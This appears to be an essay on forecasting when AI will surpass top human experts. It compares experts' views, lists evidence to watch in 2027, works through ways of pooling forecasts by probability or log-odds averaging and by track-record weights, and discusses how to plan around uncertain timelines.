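Much of the disagreement about timelines comes from different views of these limits. In a November discussion hosted by Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil attributed the gap mainly to how much each of them believed in a "software-only singularity".

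In that scenario, computing power stays fixed and real data barely grows, but better AI uses both more efficiently. That produces still better AI, and the cycle continues long enough to fit roughly ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10 to 20% chance of this within three years. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He also expects faster research to fix most of today's weaknesses, such as models needing too much data to learn something.

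People can therefore agree about when AI will automate AI research and still disagree about what happens next. If Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave a 70% chance that AI fully automates AI research by early 2028, Kokotajlo's 50% chance of AI beyond every human expert before 2029 would require about a 71% chance that automation leads to such AI by then. Erdil's 20% would require about 29%. METR's assessment is mostly relevant to whether AI will automate research. It is relevant to what follows only as far as it shows that labour can substitute for computing power.

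Others have moved towards Kokotajlo's view. Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, said this was seriously wrong. Being this surprised is a good reason to change a forecast, but both were reacting to an estimate whose best evidence is still undisclosed.

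Several observations in 2027 could separate the two views.

| What to watch in 2027 | Would favour Kokotajlo | Would favour Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress when compute grows no faster than before | Rises well above twice the old pace | Stays near twice the old pace or falls back |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads (26% in August 2026, under 1% in February) | Passes half by the middle of the year | Levels off well below half |
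| Source of the main ideas in new models | Mostly agents | Still mostly people |
| 80% horizon on a fixed set of real assignments | Doubles every few months | Keeps growing much more slowly than the 50% horizon |
| What researchers would trade to keep their agents | Far more headcount and more computing power | More headcount, but hardly any computing power |
| Learning on the job | Agents improve from a few corrections | Each new skill still needs large amounts of training |

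The pace of progress is the most informative of these, if outsiders can see it for unreleased models and for more than one company. The share of research that Claude leads is less useful, because Anthropic decides what counts as leading. Higher spending on agents would favour neither side, since both sides expect companies to use agents more.

Some impressive results would also not settle the dispute, because they are consistent with longer timelines. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

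A deliberate slowdown would make the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. If companies hold back their research in 2027, slower progress will be weak evidence for Erdil's view, because Kokotajlo's forecast assumes they won't.

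## How to combine the sources into one forecast

Evidence from 2027 may narrow the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil, but anyone making plans now needs a forecast before it arrives. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that when well-informed people keep disagreeing, most people should adopt a wide distribution that gives serious weight to all their views, rather than pick a side.

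One reason to avoid a narrow forecast is that you would be treating people who know as much as you do as almost certainly wrong, when they probably see things more clearly than you about half the time. Another is that the forecasters themselves are unsure. Ord describes a forecast Kokotajlo made before the autumn of 2026 for the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, the 10th percentile was 2027, and the 90th was after 2050.

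The ranges for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, were much wider. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Ord's range for AI with transformative effects is 3 to 100 years away, with a median of 2038.

Ord makes a good case for a wide distribution, but says less about where its middle should be. Giving equal weight to Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil produces a much earlier median than giving equal weight to thousands of surveyed researchers. Widening a forecast adds probability to both tails, as the lognormal example showed, so a forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each source.

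### One milestone, up to date

The example below combines a survey, a difficulty estimate and a trend forecast into one probability that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2030. The probabilities and weights are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

Overall, the experts in LEAP's survey gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. If the yearly chance is constant, that implies about a 7% chance by the end of 2030. The experts answered in the spring of 2026, so the figure needs updating for later news. Suppose the autumn's news was twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. That doubles the odds and raises the 7% to about 13%.

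TED-AI is also harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates a similar gap, from AGI to AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year and a 50% chance that it takes less than four. TED-AI only has to match top experts, so it should take less time. If TED-AI follows by the deadline in three-quarters of the cases where AGI arrives early, which is a generous assumption, the survey's figure is about 10%.

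At the corrected growth rate, effective compute reaches Cotra's short-horizon and genome anchors by 2030. These two have between a quarter and a third of the weight that remains after removing the lifetime anchor, which has already failed. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 lower, at about 20%. The example uses 20% for the difficulty estimate because compute may not be the only thing missing.

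The trend estimate starts with Lifland and colleagues, who give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If we take the midpoint, 50%, and assume that TED-AI has a 25% chance of arriving in each of the next three years if it hasn't already, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is 79%. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Including a 10% chance of a slowdown that delays TED-AI past 2030 lowers the estimate to about 70%.

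When updating an old forecast, it is better to ask what has happened since it was made, and how much more likely that was if the milestone is close than if it is far off. Extending the forecast's past revisions is not enough. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. Someone who extended that pattern would have expected a still earlier date next, but by January 2026 Lifland's median was later, at 2035.

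### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The simplest way to pool the three figures is a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

where each *p* is a source's probability, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.4 for the survey, 0.3 for difficulty and 0.3 for the trend, the result is 4% + 6% + 21% = 31%.

The main alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*):

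ln(P/(1 − P)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The log odds for 10%, 20% and 70% are about −2.20, −1.39 and 0.85. Their weighted average is −1.04, which corresponds to 26%. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, averaging probabilities gives 43% and averaging log odds gives 39%.

Changing the weights therefore moves the answer by 12 or 13 percentage points, while changing the rule moves it by only 4 or 5. Weights also mattered more on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. Averaging log odds gave a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.130, against 0.138 for averaging probabilities. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, about twice the improvement from changing the rule. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* concludes that the weights matter much more than the rule and suggests weighting forecasts by track record and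 recency.

The better rule depends on why the sources disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging probabilities is right when exactly one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. Suppose either current trends lead straight to TED-AI, and it has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030, or they miss something essential, and the chance is 10%. If both possibilities are equally likely, the overall chance is 40%. Averaging the log odds would give 34%, which is too low.

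Averaging log odds is more suitable when forecasters have weighed largely the same evidence but disagree about how strong it is. Each new piece of independent evidence adds to the log odds, so *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets averaging them as averaging the experts' evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, also favour this kind of pooling when people share their information. They consider averaging probabilities a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not a well-justified way to find the truth.

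The rules differ most when one source gives a very low probability. If the survey's figure were 0.1% instead of 10%, the first set of weights would give 27% by averaging probabilities but only 5% by averaging log odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents the sensitivity of log odds averaging to such figures as an advantage, since an expert who gives a very low probability may know something important. But if the surveyed researchers are overconfident, this sensitivity will make the combined forecast too low.

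The best way to average forecasts also depends on how the result will be used. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and a precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 3%. Averaging probabilities gives about 5%, so the precaution is worth taking, but averaging log odds gives about 1%. If one expert is right and nobody can tell which, 5% gives the correct expected loss. *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from a similar case, in which someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know whom to trust.

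Forecasts of AI timelines involve both kinds of disagreement. The trend and difficulty forecasts differ partly over whether benchmarks capture everything that matters, which is close to an either-or question. LEAP's experts, by contrast, gave overall judgements based on much of the same evidence as everyone else. Averaging probabilities seems the better default here, with averaging log odds as a check. A five-point difference between the two results is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

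The third rule, multiplying the sources' odds, would be a mistake here. It is meant for forecasters who start from the same prior probability and then each see independent evidence. With three sources, the combined odds are the product of their odds divided by the square of the prior odds, so that the prior counts only once. Applied to 10%, 20% and 70%, the rule gives 6% with a prior of 50%, 51% with a prior of 20%, and 84% with a prior of 10%. With the 10% prior, the survey's 10% counts as no evidence either way, and the other two sources count as evidence for early arrival. The three sources have neither a common prior nor independent evidence, so none of these results means much.

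A single date also hides part of what pooling does. The next table extends the example to later years, again with illustrative inputs.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Difficulty | 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Trend | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Average, weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 31% | 46% | 54% | 70% |
| Log odds, same weights | 26% | 46% | 58% | 76% |
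| Average, weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 43% | 59% | 66% | 79% |
| Log odds, same weights | 39% | 62% | 72% | 85% |

With either set of weights, averaging probabilities leaves more chance of both very early and very late arrival. This fits Ord's argument because it preserves more of the disagreement. With this method, moving 0.2 of the weight from the survey to the trend brings the median forward from about 2038 to 2033.

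### Setting weights by track record

The choice of weights can shift the forecast by five years, so it needs a better basis than taste. If each source represents a different model of how AI develops, its weight can be the probability that its model is right, which we can update with new evidence using Bayes' rule.

Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in a slow model and 20% confident in a fast one. The slow model gave some event a 7% chance, which is what Todd gave AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The fast model gave it 50%. If the event happens, the weight of the slow model becomes

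(0.8 × 0.07) / (0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.056 / 0.156 ≈ 36%

One surprising event is enough to make the fast model more likely than the slow one. But the slow model keeps over a third of the weight, because the forecaster started out fairly sure of it and the event had only a 50% chance under the fast model.

Forecasters can exaggerate this effect by counting related successes separately. If five such events happen and the forecaster treats them as independent, the slow model's weight falls to about 0.02%. If a single advance in AI caused all five, the other four add no evidence, and the weight stays at 36%. The truth is probably in between. For example, if the slow model gives each of the other four a 60% chance after the first success, and the fast model gives each an 80% chance, the slow model's weight falls to about 15%. Forecasters should treat the five mathematical results of autumn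 2026 as partly related in this way.

Forecasters, too, may not be independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small world of nonprofits in which warnings became much more urgent within a few weeks, and names METR's November report as the most influential new evidence. If several people move their forecasts earlier after reading the same report, they shouldn't count as separate confirmations of it. The same applies to methods. In August 2026, each forecaster in Lifland and colleagues' group chose their own weights for forecasts based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue, but all three used the same model of later progress.

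A forecaster also has to count evidence against the fast model. Naam found that the 80% time horizon on real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied. If this result had a 60% chance under the slow model and a 30% chance under the fast model, the slow model's weight would rise from 36% back to 53%. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI, so a smaller adjustment might be reasonable.

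The probabilities for all of these updates should come from forecasts written down before the event, because afterward it is easy to believe that the fast model always made it likely. The models often don't include a probability for the event, so the forecaster has to reconstruct one. Trying several values will show whether the conclusion depends on that guess.

Both models may also be wrong. In April 2025, two versions of the AI Futures Project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's median was 2030, partly to allow for the model being mistaken or incomplete. Alexander keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything." In the worked example, a forecaster could give a tenth of the weight to Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of AGI within four years at about 5%. That lowers the pooled forecast from 31% to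 28%. The allowance matters more when the other sources all agree on a confident forecast.

### Near and distant dates

A source that deserves a lot of weight for next year may deserve much less for 2050, because the scoring studies have tested AI forecasts mainly over one to three years, and skill at one kind of question doesn't guarantee skill at another. For example, AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse.

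Using different weights for different dates can produce contradictory forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the trend half the weight for 2030, which produces the 43% in the table. For 2035 they drop the trend and give the survey a weight of 0.6 and the difficulty estimate 0.4, and get 28%. But the chance that TED-AI arrives by 2035 can't be lower than the chance that it arrives by 2030. Dietrich and List describe the general problem, which is that pooled numbers may no longer follow the rules of probability when the weights vary from event to event.

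The forecaster can avoid this by pooling the sources' chances that the milestone arrives in each period, given that it hasn't arrived earlier. For 2031 to 2035, that chance is 11% for the survey, 25% for difficulty and 50% for the trend. With a weight of 0.6 on the survey and 0.4 on difficulty, the pooled chance is about 17%. Applying it to the 57% of cases in which TED-AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, and adding the 43% in which it has, gives a total of about 52% by 2035.

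Averaging probabilities with fixed weights already gives the trend forecast less influence over later years. The trend forecast gives a 30% chance that 2030 will pass without TED-AI, and the survey gives 90%. If that happens, Bayes' rule lowers the trend's weight from 0.5 to about 0.26. A forecaster should therefore reduce it further only if there is another reason to distrust the trend over long periods, such as a limit on companies' spending.

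### What to believe and what to plan for

A pooled forecast gives the probability of each date, but the most likely dates don't necessarily deserve the most effort. Ord recommends hedging by preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. A commenter on Ord's essay goes further and argues that most people should concentrate on early arrival, because few people are working on the problem now and each of them can make more difference. The commenter also argues that early arrival is easier to plan for, since the world would still resemble today's, and that it is more dangerous, so there is more harm to prevent. Finally, the commenter says that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, which is less true the other way round.

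This argument is about where effort achieves most, and it can be right even if early arrival is unlikely. The pooled chance of TED-AI by 2030 is 31%. If effort aimed at early arrival achieves three times as much as effort aimed at late arrival, and each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same amount of value, the best split is proportional to probability times leverage. That is 0.31 × 3 = 0.93 for early arrival and 0.69 × 1 = 0.69 for late arrival. About 57% of the effort should then go to early arrival, although its probability is still 31%.

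The factor of three is the weak point. Greater danger makes effort more valuable only if there is enough time to change the outcome. A new researcher may achieve almost nothing in six months, while someone who already advises a government could achieve a lot. People who share a forecast can therefore sensibly make different plans.

Ord thinks that people who already work on making AI go well hedge heavily against AI arriving early, and may even be betting on it. He argues that they undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. In 2009, Ord helped start Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it has more than 10,000 members, far more than it could have reached in its first few years.

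Books are a simpler case. Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real effect, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the book is worthless after that, it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. More generally, a long project worth *V* beats a short one worth *S* if

V × (1 − p) > S

where *p* is the chance that AI arrives before the long project pays off. If the book is worth twice as much as the best short project, it remains the better choice until *p* reaches 50%. If work done now is also worth one and a half times as much because so few people are doing it, the limit falls to 25%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

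Keeping belief and planning separate also makes it easier to be honest about both. An organisation that spends most of its effort on 2027 may come to describe 2027 as the expected date, and then lose credibility if that proves wrong. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community take the possibility of extreme risks in 2027 seriously, but still think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Officials can make the opposite mistake. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because experts agree that it may well not erupt.

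It is useful to check that a plan would work whether TED-AI comes early or late. A safety standard that takes effect only in 2032 would come too late if TED-AI arrives in 2028, so the regulator could issue a basic standard next year and revise it as evidence comes in. A charity that spends all its money by the end of 2028 would have nothing left if TED-AI arrives in 2040, and in the first version of the worked example there is a 69% chance that TED-AI won't have arrived even by the end of 2030. The charity could instead fund urgent work now and keep a reserve for later.

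If TED-AI arrives late, governments will have changed, and the leading companies may have too. Ord suggests that by 2035 American export controls may have helped China build its own chip industry, and high unemployment may have made stricter AI laws popular. A plan that relies on one company's goodwill or one president's support could therefore fail even if its timing is right. Training people to evaluate AI systems is safer, because governments will need them whoever is in office. Students who start a five-year course today will graduate too late if TED-AI arrives in 2028, but short courses for people who already have most of the skills would finish in time.
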